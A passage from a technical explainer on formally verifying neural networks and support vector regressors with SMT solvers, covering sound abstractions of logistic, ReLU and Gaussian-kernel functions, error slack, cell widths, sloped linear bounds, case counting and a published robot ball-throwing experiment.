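A failed check can still prove the claim for some inputs, because the theorem holds for each input separately. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* describes soundness as the guarantee that if the abstract network gives a safe output for some input, so does the concrete one. Strictly, every output that the abstract network allows for that input has to be safe. For the two-neuron network from the previous section, y = σ(2x) + σ(−2x), with cells of width 1, the check that y stays between 0.8 and 1.2 fails over the full input range. But where x is at most −0.5 or at least 0.5, the abstract model only allows outputs between 0.850 and 1.150. This proves the claim for half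 of the input range, so only the inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 need more work.

### Properties that carry over

The theorem applies to any claim that every permitted input leads to an acceptable output, not only to claims about output intervals. For example, Guidotti and colleagues wanted a grip signal to stay at 1 or above whenever the user's muscle activity was at least the level recorded in training, so that the hand would not drop an object when the user squeezed harder.

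The abstract model cannot prove claims that something exists. For example, Leofante and colleagues describe a task in which the verifier looks for an input that makes the network produce a given output. Finding such an input for the abstract model is not enough, because the concrete network may produce a different output for it. The abstract model can only show that no such input exists. They suggest that proving an output unreachable in this way could help engineers debug a network before it goes into use.

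### When the solver must find a proof

An abstract model that allowed every output for every input would be sound but useless, because we could never prove anything with it. For the cell construction, we can calculate how narrow the cells must be for a proof to succeed.

Take a network with one hidden layer and output weights c₁, …, cₘ, and let the cells have width p. Once the solver has picked an input x, the equations determine every pre-activation zⱼ, so the solver is only free to choose the outputs hⱼ. Both hⱼ and the true value σ(zⱼ) lie in the same rectangle, which is at most p/4 high, and so they differ by at most p/4. Subtracting the concrete output from the abstract one gives

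y − f(x) = c₁(h₁ − σ(z₁)) + … + cₘ(hₘ − σ(zₘ))

The bias d cancels. If C stands for |c₁| + … + |cₘ|, it follows that

|y − f(x)| ≤ pC/4

The right-hand side is the slack, the largest error that the abstraction can introduce into the output.

Now suppose the concrete model keeps a margin δ from both limits, so that a + δ ≤ f(x) ≤ b − δ on the whole box. The abstract output can leave [a, b] only if the slack is larger than δ. The solver must therefore return "unsatisfiable" once

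p ≤ 4δ/C

In the two-neuron network, both output weights are 1, so C = 2 and the slack is at most p/2. The true output is always 1, so the claim 0.8 ≤ y ≤ 1.2 has a margin of 0.2. The condition therefore guarantees a proof for p ≤ 0.4.

The proof in fact succeeds with cells up to about 0.85 wide, provided 0 is an endpoint. The general formula assumes that both neurons can be wrong by the full height of a rectangle in the same direction, which can't happen in this network. Just above x = 0, for example, the first neuron's true output is at the bottom of its rectangle, so its abstract output can only be too high. The second neuron's true output is at the top of its rectangle, so its abstract output can only be too low. This is why the real error for p = 1 is 0.231, not 0.5. The formula is much closer to the real error for the encoding that lets each neuron choose a cell at shared endpoints,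 where the error at x = 0 is 0.462.

The condition also explains why Pulina and Tacchella start the tails, the unbounded cells at both ends, where the logistic function equals p/4 and 1 − p/4. The tail rectangles are then exactly p/4 high, like the ones in the middle, and shrink with p. Tails that always started at −1 and 1 would stay about 0.269 high. If real pre-activations reached them, part of the error would remain however narrow the other cells became.

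In practice nobody knows δ in advance, since that would require knowing the network's largest and smallest outputs. But δ is positive whenever the output is strictly between a and b everywhere on the closed input box, because the network is continuous and so reaches its largest and smallest values there. In that case, an engineer who keeps halving p will eventually get a proof, given enough computing time.

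The slack also makes a "satisfiable" answer somewhat informative. If the solver finds a solution with y > b, the concrete output at that input is greater than b − pC/4. So even when the counterexample is spurious, the network's output is within the slack of its limit. In the two-neuron network with cells of width 1, the engineer learns very little from this, because the slack can be 0.5. With cells of width 0.01, the output is within 0.005 of the limit. The engineer can also ask the solver for an output above b + pC/4, and any solution is a real violation.

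### How the error grows with depth

In a deeper network, the second hidden layer receives outputs that may already be wrong. Let eₖ be the largest possible difference between the abstract and the concrete output of a neuron in hidden layer k, and suppose that the absolute values of the weights entering any neuron after the first layer add up to at most W. An error of eₖ₋₁ in the previous layer can shift a pre-activation by up to W·eₖ₋₁. The logistic function has a maximum slope of 1/4, so it passes on at most a quarter of this shift. The neuron's own rectangle then adds up to p/4:

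e₁ = p/4

eₖ = p/4 + (W/4)eₖ₋₁

How the error bound grows with depth depends on whether W is below or above 4. If W = 2, the error after one, two, three and four layers is at most 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 times p/4, and it stays below twice p/4 at any depth. If W = 8, the multiples are 1, 3, 7 and 15, and they roughly double with each further layer.

For a fixed number of layers, the error is still proportional to p, so a network with a positive margin can still be verified, but the cells may have to be much narrower. With C = 2 and a margin of 0.2, one hidden layer needs cells of width 0.4 to guarantee a proof, while four hidden layers with W = 8 need cells of width 0.027. These widths are for the worst case, in which all errors add up. If errors partly cancel, as in the two-neuron network, wider cells may be enough.

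### Outputs that touch the limit

The calculation gives no guarantee when the margin is zero. The two-neuron network always outputs exactly 1, so it satisfies y ≤ 1. But if 0 is an endpoint of a cell, the abstract model allows outputs up to 1/2 + σ(p), which is greater than 1 for every positive p. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable" however narrow the cells are, and every counterexample is spurious.

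A proof can sometimes succeed with zero margin. For example, the claim that σ(x) ≥ 0.5 for x between 0 and 1 has no margin, because σ(0) = 0.5. A single cell from 0 to 1 is still enough to prove it, since the bottom of its rectangle is exactly 0.5. The rectangles touch the curve at the endpoints of the cells, so a proof can succeed if the output reaches its limit only at those endpoints.

If the engineer is free to choose the limits, they can relax them slightly. The claim y ≤ 1.001 has a margin of 0.001 at the upper limit, which guarantees a proof with cells of width 0.002. Covering pre-activations between −2 and 2 then takes 2,000 cells per neuron.

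Some properties inherently have zero margin. Leofante and colleagues list equivalence as one, which requires two networks to give the same output for every permitted input. An engineer might want to prove it before replacing a large network with a smaller one. If we abstract two identical copies of the two-neuron network separately, with cells of width 1, their outputs for the same x can differ by 0.462, and no positive cell width eliminates the difference. Leofante and colleagues also give a version that only requires the outputs to differ by less than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, any cell width below 0.01 is enough to prove this version for the two copies.

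## How tight can the linear bounds be, and what does tightness cost?

Flat bounds need very narrow cells when the margin is small. For the two-neuron network y = σ(2x) + σ(−2x), guaranteeing a proof of y ≤ 1.001 took 2,000 cells per neuron with flat bounds and 20 with sloped bounds. The solver can handle both kinds because both are linear.

### Flat and sloped bounds

A flat bound stays constant while the curve rises within a cell, so its error can be up to p/4 in a cell of width p.

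A sloped bound such as h ≤ mz + b follows the rise, so its error comes only from the bend in the curve. The second derivative measures the bend. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives it as

σ″(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z)).

This is positive for z < 0, where the curve is convex (bends upwards), and negative for z > 0, where it is concave (bends downwards). The inflection point is at z = 0.

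The chord is the straight line joining the points where the curve enters and leaves the cell, and a tangent touches the curve at one point and has the same slope there. The direction in which the curve bends determines which of these lines bounds it from above and which from below.

- In a cell with z ≥ 0, the chord never rises above the curve, so it is the lower bound. A tangent never falls below the curve, so it is the upper bound.
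- In a cell with z ≤ 0, the chord is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound.

Over an interval of length p, a chord differs from the curve by at most Mp²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the curve's second derivative. For the logistic function σ, M = 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096, reached where σ(z) is about 0.21 or 0.79. The chord's error is therefore at most about 0.012p².

Adding a tangent at the middle of the cell doesn't raise this limit. At distance t from the middle, the chord is off by at most M(p²/4 − t²)/2 and the tangent by at most Mt²/2. These bounds add up to Mp²/8, so the strip between the two lines is at most 0.012p² thick.

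| Cell width p | Largest error, flat | Largest error, sloped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.00012 |

The output slack of a network with one hidden layer therefore falls from pC/4 to 0.012p²C, where C is the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. In the two-neuron network, C = 2, so a margin of 0.001 allows cells of width 0.2, and 20 cells cover the range from −2 to 2.

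Flat cells are loosest around z = 0, where the curve is steepest, and sloped cells are loosest around z = ±1.3, where it bends most.

### The cell from 0 to 1

In this cell the flat bounds are 0.5 ≤ h ≤ 0.731. The sloped bounds are the chord, 0.5 + 0.2311z, and the tangent at z = 0.5. At that point the tangent has height σ(0.5) ≈ 0.6225 and slope 0.6225 × 0.3775 ≈ 0.2350, so its equation is about 0.5050 + 0.2350z.

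| z | σ(z) | Flat bounds allow | Sloped bounds allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.731 | 0.5 to 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.6225 | 0.5 to 0.731 | 0.6155 to 0.6225 |
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.5 to 0.731 | 0.7311 to 0.7400 |

The strip is at most 0.0089 thick, about a twenty-sixth of the rectangle's height. The solver still receives two clauses for the cell, with constants rounded outwards:

- z < 0 or z > 1 or h ≥ 0.5 + 0.231z
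- z < 0 or z > 1 or h ≤ 0.505 + 0.2351z

At z = 1 the tangent allows 0.740, more than the flat bound allows. An engineer who uses an SMT solver can include both bounds. Many fast verifiers can't, because they use bound propagation, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. It keeps exactly two lines per neuron, so these verifiers have to choose what to give up. For example, *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) chooses lines that never take a neuron's output outside [σ(l), σ(u)], where l and u are the ends of its pre-activation range.

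### Cells that contain the inflection point

If cells start at multiples of p, zero is always an endpoint. If we divide a neuron's range evenly instead, zero can fall inside a cell, where the curve is convex on one side of zero and concave on the other. The easiest fix is to split that cell at zero.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no cut. The upper line starts on the curve at the left end of the cell and touches it again to the right of 0. The lower line starts on the curve at the right end and touches it again to the left of 0. The touching points have no formula, so the program finds them by binary search. A small search error is harmless if we round the slopes up, because a steeper line through the left end is still above the curve and a steeper line through the right end is still below it. For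 the cell [−1, 1], the strip between the lines is 0.0093 thick, while the rectangle is 0.462 high.

LeCates and Wu write that the chord crosses the curve in such a cell and so cannot be a bound. This is true of cells centred on 0, but in some off-centre cells the chord is a valid bound. In the cell [−2, 0.5], for example, the chord never falls below the curve, and it is a tighter upper bound than the tangent from the left end, which touches the curve at about z = 0.92, outside the cell. The chord is the better choice whenever the touching point lies outside the cell.

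### No cells at all

The same construction works for a neuron's whole range. In the two-neuron network both pre-activations lie in [−2, 2], and one pair of lines encloses the curve there:

0.204z + 0.4726 ≤ h ≤ 0.204z + 0.5274

Since z₂ = −z₁, the sloped parts cancel when we add the two outputs, so the linear bounds give a range of 0.945 to 1.055 for y, whose true value is always 1.

| Bounds on each neuron | Output range |
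|---|---|
| 4 flat cells | 0.769 to 1.231 |
| 8 flat cells | 0.878 to 1.122 |
| 1 pair of sloped lines | 0.945 to 1.055 |
| 4 sloped cells | 0.988 to 1.012 |

One pair of lines is more accurate here than eight flat cells, and the solver can use it to prove 0.8 ≤ y ≤ 1.2 immediately because it has no cases to examine.

This only works because the range is short. On [−10, 10], the best lines of this kind are 0.48 apart, and the upper one reaches 1.48 at the right end. The method in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) had the same limitation. It tunes the slope of the tangents until no tighter pair of lines exists for the neuron, but it could not fully exploit this tuning when pre-activation ranges were wide.

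### Choosing the slope

The upper line for the cell [0, 1] could have touched the curve at any point, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, make every slope safe to try. They fix a slope m and then shift the line up just far enough:

b(m) = the largest value of σ(z) − mz in the cell

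The largest value occurs either at an end of the cell or where the curve has slope m. The curve has slope m at z = ln(s/(1 − s)), where s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), so a program has at most four points to compare. In the cell [0, 1], m = 0 gives b = 0.731, which is the flat bound, and m = 0.2311 gives b = 0.5071, which is the chord moved up until it touches the curve. To handle rounding, we can pick a slope with few decimals and then round b up.

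Because every slope gives a valid bound, an optimiser can adjust all the slopes in a network at once to tighten the final output bound, but this takes much longer than using fixed slopes. Kern and colleagues tested a logistic network with six layers of 500 neurons on 100 images of handwritten digits, trying to prove that small changes to an image would not change the network's answer. An established method, α-CROWN, proved 27 cases in 16 seconds with its initial slopes and 33 in 3,185 seconds after optimisation. Their own method proved 29 cases in 205 seconds before optimisation and 33 in 4,966 seconds after. The older bounds were therefore about as good for the logistic function. The gains were larger for less common activation functions such as z·tanh(z), where the new method proved 86 cases on a smaller network and α-CROWN proved 9.

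### Rectified linear units

To express the rectified linear unit r(z) = max(0, z) exactly, Albarghouthi uses two implications:

- if z > 0 then h = z
- if z ≤ 0 then h = 0

This requires one case split per neuron and loses no precision. If the range [l, u] lies entirely on one side of 0, only one case can occur, so no split is needed.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, encloses the function without any split. For l < 0 < u, three inequalities hold together:

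- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because a maximum is at least as large as each of its arguments. The third is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). When z is between l and 0, the function is 0 and the chord is at least 0. When z is between 0 and u, the chord exceeds z by −l(u − z)/(u − l), which is nonnegative because l < 0 and z ≤ u.

The inequalities form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the function's graph, so any linear inequality that holds on the graph also holds on the whole triangle. Therefore, no set of linear inequalities in z and h can be tighter unless it uses an "or". The gap between the triangle's upper edge and the graph is largest at z = 0, where it is −lu/(u − l), or 0.5 for the range [−1, 1].

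The network y = r(x) − r(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, outputs 0 until x = 0, then rises to 0.5 and stays there. If we use triangles for both neurons, the solver cannot prove that y ≤ 0.6, because it can choose x = 0.5, h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0. This gives y = 0.75, a spurious counterexample. Splitting only the first neuron is enough to prove the claim. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y cannot be positive. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x, and the triangle's inequality h₂ ≥ x − 0.5 gives y ≤ 0.5.

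In *pyNeVer*, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella measured this compromise with a tool that uses polytopes (many-sided regions) instead of an SMT solver. They picked nine true claims about aircraft collision-avoidance networks that triangles alone had failed to prove.

| Treatment of the neurons | Claims proved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles only | 0 of 9 | 24 seconds |
| At most one neuron per layer split | 7 of 9 | 148 seconds |
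| Exact splits wherever needed | 9 of 9 | 1,422 seconds |

Constraints that include a neuron's individual inputs can be tighter than the triangle. Let h = r(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the triangle allows h = 0.5. Since x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0, h cannot exceed x₂, and adding the constraint h ≤ x₂ forces the correct value of 0. For rectified linear units, a complete set of such constraints can be exponentially large, according to *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024), which extends the idea to S-shaped functions. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses constraints that link several neurons, but only for part of the network because they take a lot of computation.

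### Counting the cases

Albarghouthi points out that a linear problem without any "or" can be solved in polynomial time. The extra computation comes from the cases, since n neurons with k cells each give up to kⁿ combinations. Twenty neurons with eight cells each give up to 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, which would take a solver more than 36,000 years to check at a million per second. Twenty rectified linear units with one split each give only about a million combinations.

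Solvers avoid most of this work by learning clauses that forbid contradictory choices. In the two-neuron network, one such clause forbids the two pre-activations from both lying in [1, 2]. If the network had 18 more neurons with eight cells each, this clause would eliminate 8¹⁸ combinations, about 18 quadrillion.

A clause that involves fewer neurons eliminates more combinations. Ehlers shortens clauses by allowing each neuron's case constraints to be violated for a penalty and minimising the total penalty, which helps identify the neurons responsible for the contradiction. His solver also uses triangles for neurons whose case is undecided, so it can often reject a partial choice of cases before deciding the rest.

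Shared inputs also rule out most combinations. Suppose all 20 neurons are in the first hidden layer and depend on a single input x. Each neuron has seven boundaries between its eight cells, and each boundary corresponds to at most one value of x. These values, at most 140 in total, divide the input range into at most 141 pieces, and the combination of cells is the same throughout each piece. At most 141 of the about 10¹⁸ combinations can therefore occur, apart from any that occur only at boundary points.

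With d inputs, the maximum number of combinations is the sum of (n choose i)(k − 1)ⁱ for i from 0 to d. For the same 20 neurons, that is 9,451 with two inputs and about 4.8 billion with six, the number of inputs in the robot-arm example. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals kⁿ and the limit doesn't help. Combinations in deeper layers are harder to limit this way, since the pre-activations there depend on abstract outputs that the solver can vary within the bounds.

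Li and colleagues use Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets, to bound clause length in terms of the number of inputs, d. In the first hidden layer, choosing a cell for a neuron confines the input to a slab between two parallel planes. If the chosen slabs have no common point inside the input box, then some d + 1 or fewer of them have none there either, so a clause that rules out the combination needs to mention at most d + 1 neurons. For shallow networks with a fixed number of inputs, they prove that the number of rounds their solver needs grows only polynomially with network size. In their experiments, the shorter clauses made the search up to 13 times faster.

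The limit of d + 1 applies to cells that contradict one another. If an input can reach a combination of cells and the solver rejects that combination only because its outputs are safe, the explanation may involve every neuron, and the resulting clause then rules out very few other combinations.

### Where to use the cells

A single convex bound per neuron is easy for the solver to handle, but if the bound is too loose, more computing time won't produce a proof. Dividing a neuron's input range into cells can make the error as small as we like, but each neuron we divide multiplies the number of possible cell combinations. It therefore makes sense to use sloped bounds first and add cells only where they reduce the output error most.

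Equal cell widths are rarely the best choice. Let y = 9σ(z₁) + σ(z₂), where each pre-activation has a range of length 4. With k flat cells, a neuron with output weight c adds at most c/k to the error. Eight cells for each neuron give an error of at most 9/8 + 1/8 = 1.25 and 64 combinations. Giving the first neuron 12 cells and the second 4 keeps the total at 16 cells but reduces the error bound to 1 and the number of combinations to 48.

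*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh et al., 2026) automates this choice. Its program calculates the smallest error each neuron can have with each number of linear pieces, weights these errors by their effect on the output, and divides a fixed total of pieces among the neurons. The test networks had 20 to 22,000 parameters and were Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shapes of their activation functions during training. The output bounds were consistently narrower than when every neuron got the same number of pieces, and the total time was roughly the same. Planning the division can take a significant share of that time on small networks, but an engineer can reuse the abstraction to check many claims about the same network.

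## How is a support vector regressor abstracted?

A support vector regressor adds up kernel values in the same way that a perceptron's output neuron adds up activations:

f(x) = α₁K(s₁, x) + … + αₘK(sₘ, x) + d

The solver can use this sum as it stands, and how much abstraction the kernel values need depends on the kernel.

### Linear and polynomial kernels

The linear kernel multiplies each input by the matching coordinate of the support vector and adds the products. If sᵢⱼ is coordinate j of support vector i, the whole regressor collapses into one weighted sum,

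f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + d, with wⱼ = α₁s₁ⱼ + … + αₘsₘⱼ

This is already linear, so there is nothing to abstract and the solver's answer is exact.

Collapsing the sum matters if we use interval arithmetic instead of a solver. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella point out that each input occurs only once in the collapsed sum, but once per support vector in the original. For example, if f(x) = x − 2x and x is between 0 and 1, bounding the two terms separately gives [−2, 1], while the collapsed form −x gives the correct range, [−1, 0]. An SMT solver finds the correct range from either form.

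A polynomial kernel adds a constant to the same sum of products and raises the result to a power. This is a weighted sum followed by a function of one variable, like a neuron, so the cells used for the perceptron work here too. An even power decreases below 0 and increases above it, so 0 should be an endpoint of a cell.

### Why the Gaussian kernel is harder

The Gaussian kernel e^(−γ‖s − x‖²) rises as the input approaches the support vector and falls again beyond it. On the cell from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, e^(−x²) is about 0.779 at both ends but reaches 1 in the middle. If we used the endpoint values as bounds, as we did for the logistic function, we would fix the kernel value at 0.779 and exclude nearly everything the regressor does in that cell. We can avoid this by cutting the cell at the support vector or raising the upper bound to 1.

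The abstraction is harder with several inputs, because the kernel then depends on a sum of squares instead of a weighted sum. We could divide the input space into boxes and bound the kernel on each, but splitting each of six inputs into ten intervals gives a million boxes, and every box needs bounds for every support vector.

### Squares first, then the exponential

It is cheaper to enclose the kernel in two stages, because each stage involves a function of only one variable. We can also avoid a separate square for every pair of input and support vector by multiplying out the distance:

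(xⱼ − sᵢⱼ)² = xⱼ² − 2sᵢⱼxⱼ + sᵢⱼ²

Only xⱼ² is nonlinear, and it is the same for all support vectors. The abstract model therefore needs one variable qⱼ for the square of each input, one variable rᵢ for each squared distance and one variable kᵢ for each kernel value. Two kinds of equation are exact:

- rᵢ = (q₁ − 2sᵢ₁x₁ + sᵢ₁²) + … + (qₙ − 2sᵢₙxₙ + sᵢₙ²)
- y = α₁k₁ + … + αₘkₘ + d

The square is convex, so on any cell its chord is an upper bound and its tangents are lower bounds. For a cell from u to v, with the tangent at the middle, the constraints are:

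- if u ≤ xⱼ ≤ v then qⱼ ≤ (u + v)xⱼ − uv
- if u ≤ xⱼ ≤ v then qⱼ ≥ (u + v)xⱼ − (u + v)²/4

The two lines are parallel, and for a cell of width p they are exactly p²/4 apart, wherever the cell is. If x lies between 10 and 10.5, the gap is 0.0625. Flat bounds would only place x² between 100 and 110.25, and an error of that size would be far larger than the squared distance from x to a support vector at 10, which is at most 0.25.

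The exponential e^(−γr) is decreasing, so the bounds from the two ends swap:

if a ≤ rᵢ ≤ b then e^(−γb) ≤ kᵢ ≤ e^(−γa)

It is also convex, so we can again use the chord as an upper bound and a tangent as a lower bound. Unlike the logistic function, neither stage has an inflection point. We should add the constraint rᵢ ≥ 0 because squared distances are never negative, but the lower bounds on the squares can be.

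With six inputs, 50 support vectors, and ten cells for each square and each exponential, the model has 560 cells instead of a million boxes.

The soundness theorem applies as before, since the real squares, distances and kernel values satisfy all these constraints. We can also calculate the error. Suppose the cells for the inputs have width p and the cells for the distances have width P. The squares can shift a distance by at most np²/4, and the exponential passes on at most γ times this shift. Its own strip is at most γ²P²/8 thick, so a kernel value can be wrong by at most

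γnp²/4 + γ²P²/8

For six inputs, γ = 1 and both widths equal to 0.1, this is about 0.016. Multiplying it by |α₁| + … + |αₘ| gives the slack in the output.

### The sign of a coefficient

The solver has an upper and a lower bound on each kernel value kᵢ. If αᵢ is positive, the upper bound on kᵢ limits how large the output can be. If αᵢ is negative, the lower bound does, because a smaller kernel value then means a larger output.

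If y = 2k₁ − 3k₂, with k₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and k₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, the largest output is 2·0.6 − 3·0.1 = 0.9 and the smallest is 2·0.4 − 3·0.3 = −0.1. Using the upper bound for both kernels would give a maximum of 0.3, which could lead to a false proof that the regressor stays within a limit it exceeds.

An engineer who only wants to prove an upper limit on the output can omit the lower bounds on kernels with positive coefficients and the upper bounds on kernels with negative coefficients. This halves the number of bounds on kernel values without losing precision, because the omitted bounds don't limit how high the output can go.

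Both cases occur in practice because standard training makes the coefficients add up to zero. Unless all the coefficients are zero, some are positive and some are negative.

### A regressor with two support vectors

To keep the arithmetic short, the following example has two positive coefficients:

f(x) = e^(−x²) + e^(−(x − 1)²), with x between 0 and 1

The support vectors are 0 and 1. The largest output is about 1.558, at x = 0.5, and the claim is that f(x) ≤ 1.75.

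With one input, we can put constant bounds on each squared distance. We first use two cells of width 0.5. In the cell from 0 to 0.5, x² is between 0 and 0.25, so the first kernel value k₁ is between 0.779 and 1. The other squared distance, (x − 1)², is between 0.25 and 1, so k₂ is between 0.368 and 0.779. The upper bound on the output is therefore 1 + 0.779 = 1.779. The other cell is the mirror image and gives the same bound.

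This is too high to prove the claim. The solver can report a violation at x = 0.25, with k₁ = 0.99, k₂ = 0.77 and y = 1.76, but it is spurious because the real output at that x is about 1.509. The upper bound on k₁ comes from the left end of the cell and the upper bound on k₂ from the right end, so no single x reaches both.

Cells of width 0.25 bring the two ends closer together:

| x | k₁ | k₂ | y |
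|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.939 to 1 | 0.368 to 0.570 | 1.307 to 1.570 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.779 to 0.939 | 0.570 to 0.779 | 1.349 to 1.718 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.570 to 0.779 | 0.779 to 0.939 | 1.349 to 1.718 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.368 to 0.570 | 0.939 to 1 | 1.307 to 1.570 |

The output is now at most 1.718, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the claim holds.

Gaussian kernels generally need narrower flat cells than logistic neurons because the steepest slope of e^(−γx²) is about 0.858√γ, compared with 0.25 for the logistic function. The claim here has a margin of about 0.192. Calculating from the steepest slope guarantees a proof only for cells up to 0.11 wide, but cells of width 0.25 are enough because the two kernels are steepest in different places.

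Sloped bounds prove the claim without any cells. The tangent to the square at x = 0.5 gives x² ≥ x − 0.25. The two squared distances sum to 2x² − 2x + 1, which is therefore at least 0.5. Both squared distances are between 0 and 1, where the chord gives e^(−r) ≤ 1 − 0.632r. Adding the chord bounds for the two terms gives y ≤ 2 − 0.632·0.5 = 1.684.

| Bounds | Largest output allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 flat cells | 1.779 |
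| 4 flat cells | 1.718 |
| 8 flat cells | 1.648 |
| Sloped lines, no cells | 1.684 |
| True maximum | 1.558 |

### The published abstraction

Leofante and Tacchella used flat bounds. They treated the kernel as a bell curve G centred on the support vector and gave three rules for an interval of width p:

- If the interval contains the support vector, the kernel value is between the smaller endpoint value and 1.
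- If it doesn't, the kernel value is between the two endpoint values.
- Outside a central region from x₀ to x₁, the kernel value is between 0 and G(x₀).

The points x₀ and x₁ are placed where the curve G is at least an order of magnitude lower than its peak. If they stay fixed, the error beyond them does not shrink with p, as with a perceptron's tails. When G(x₀) is 0.1, every support vector far from the input can add as much as 0.1·|αᵢ| to the slack.

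Taken literally, the rule for the tails is also unsound for an interval that straddles x₀. Suppose γ = 1, the support vector is 0 and the central region runs from x₀ = −1.6 to x₁ = 1.6. The interval from −2 to −1.5 is not entirely inside the region, so its upper bound is G(−1.6) ≈ 0.077, but the kernel reaches 0.105 at −1.5. The paper's solver constraints avoid this problem because they apply the tail bounds only where x ≤ x₀ or x > x₁.

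Leofante and Tacchella wrote out these constraints for a regressor with a single input. Their experiment had two inputs, but they did not explain how they encoded the squared distance in that case.

### Throwing a ball at a goal

In the experiment, an agent in a robot simulator throws a ball across a fenced field towards a goal. The ball can bounce off the side walls, and in some cases there is an obstacle in the way. The agent chooses the sideways force, between −20 and 20 newtons, and the forward force, between 10 and 20 newtons. The regressor uses these two forces to predict how far from the centre of the goal the ball will arrive.

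To save throws, the agent used active learning, asking for new examples only where they seemed most useful. Leofante and Tacchella compared two such strategies with random sampling. When they allowed only straight shots, the active strategies needed about 15 extra examples on average to reach the target accuracy, while random sampling needed 40. When they also allowed shots off the walls, all three strategies reached the limit of 100 examples in at least half of the runs.

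They then used the solver MathSAT to verify a property they called stability, which means that if two inputs are at most δ apart, the regressor's outputs for them differ by at most ε. If the first input is fixed, its output is a constant c, so stability becomes an ordinary limit on the output, which must stay between c − ε and c + ε for every input within δ of the first. They started with a small ε and increased it whenever the solver found a real violation.

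They compared the results with Gaussian process regression, which learns a probability distribution over functions that fit the data. It returns a prediction together with an uncertainty σ, so it has a built-in measure of how far the prediction may be off. The comparison used a single pair of forces, −17.8 and 10.3 newtons:

| Samples | Regressor: mean error | ε | Time | Gaussian process: mean error | σ | Time |
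|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.38 | 465 s | 0.106 | 0.291 | 3 s |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 2,042 s | 0.095 | 0.303 | 7 s |
| 40 | 0.030 | 0.42 | 7,480 s | 0.099 | 0.280 | 14 s |

In the simulator, the correct output for this input was −0.051, and the outputs for nearby inputs ranged from −0.508 to 0.196, so the largest real deviation was 0.457. Leofante and Tacchella concluded that the solver's bounds came closer to the real ones as the number of samples grew. The rise of ε from 0.38 to 0.42 fits this, although one input is weak evidence. They also found the Gaussian process too conservative. With 10 samples, two standard deviations either side of its prediction cover roughly −0.73 to 0.43, much wider than the real range.

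With 10 samples, obtaining the solver's guarantee took about 140 times as long as running the Gaussian process, and with 40 it took more than 500 times as long. Narrower cells may explain part of this increase, since p was 0.09 in the first two runs and 0.06 in the last.

With 40 samples, the reported output interval for the chosen input was −0.053 to −0.033. Allowing a further 0.42 in each direction gives a range of −0.473 to 0.387 for nearby inputs, but the simulator's real outputs go as low as −0.508. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the regressor, not the ball. The regressor has a low mean error, but *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes that a low mean error does not imply a small worst-case error.

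The uncertainty from a Gaussian process instead describes how far the prediction may be from the true function. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024) derives both deterministic and probabilistic bounds on this error when the noise in the data has a known limit.

The abstraction for support vector regressors also works for the prediction of a Gaussian process with zero mean and the usual covariance function, because that prediction is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernel values. The only difference is that the sum generally includes every training point. The uncertainty σ would need extra bounds because its formula multiplies kernel values together.

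### Affine forms instead of a solver

Ranzato and Zanella verified support vector classifiers without using an SMT solver. A classifier with two classes computes the same kind of sum as a regressor and returns only its sign. The classifier is robust at an input if the sign stays the same for all inputs in a small box around that input, so a tight enough bound on the sum proves robustness.

One bound comes from interval arithmetic, which can be very loose when a variable appears more than once. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, multiplying its interval by itself gives [−0.25, 0.25], although a square cannot be negative. With γ = 1, the resulting upper bound on the kernel value is 1.284, while the true maximum is 1. Treating the square as a single operation fixes this example, but each input still appears once for every support vector.

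Affine forms track these repetitions by representing each quantity as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, an input x between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is its unknown. If another quantity contains −0.5e, the two terms cancel when we add the quantities. Nonlinear steps introduce errors, and a full affine form adds a new unknown for each error. This would be slow with thousands of support vectors, so Ranzato and Zanella used reduced affine forms, which collect all these errors in one extra term.

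In the example with two support vectors, x² becomes 0.375 + 0.5e with an error of up to 0.125, and (x − 1)² becomes 0.375 − 0.5e with an error of the same size. Next, we enclose each exponential between two parallel lines and add the results. The multiples of e cancel:

| Method, without cells | Output range |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.736 to 2 |
| Reduced affine forms | 1.188 to 1.835 |
| True range | 1.368 to 1.558 |

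Affine forms give much tighter bounds than intervals here but still cannot prove that f(x) ≤ 1.75. With the sloped constraints, the solver reached a bound of 1.684 because it could also use the fact that squared distances are never negative. Affine forms are not always tighter than intervals, so Ranzato and Zanella computed both bounds and kept the overlap.

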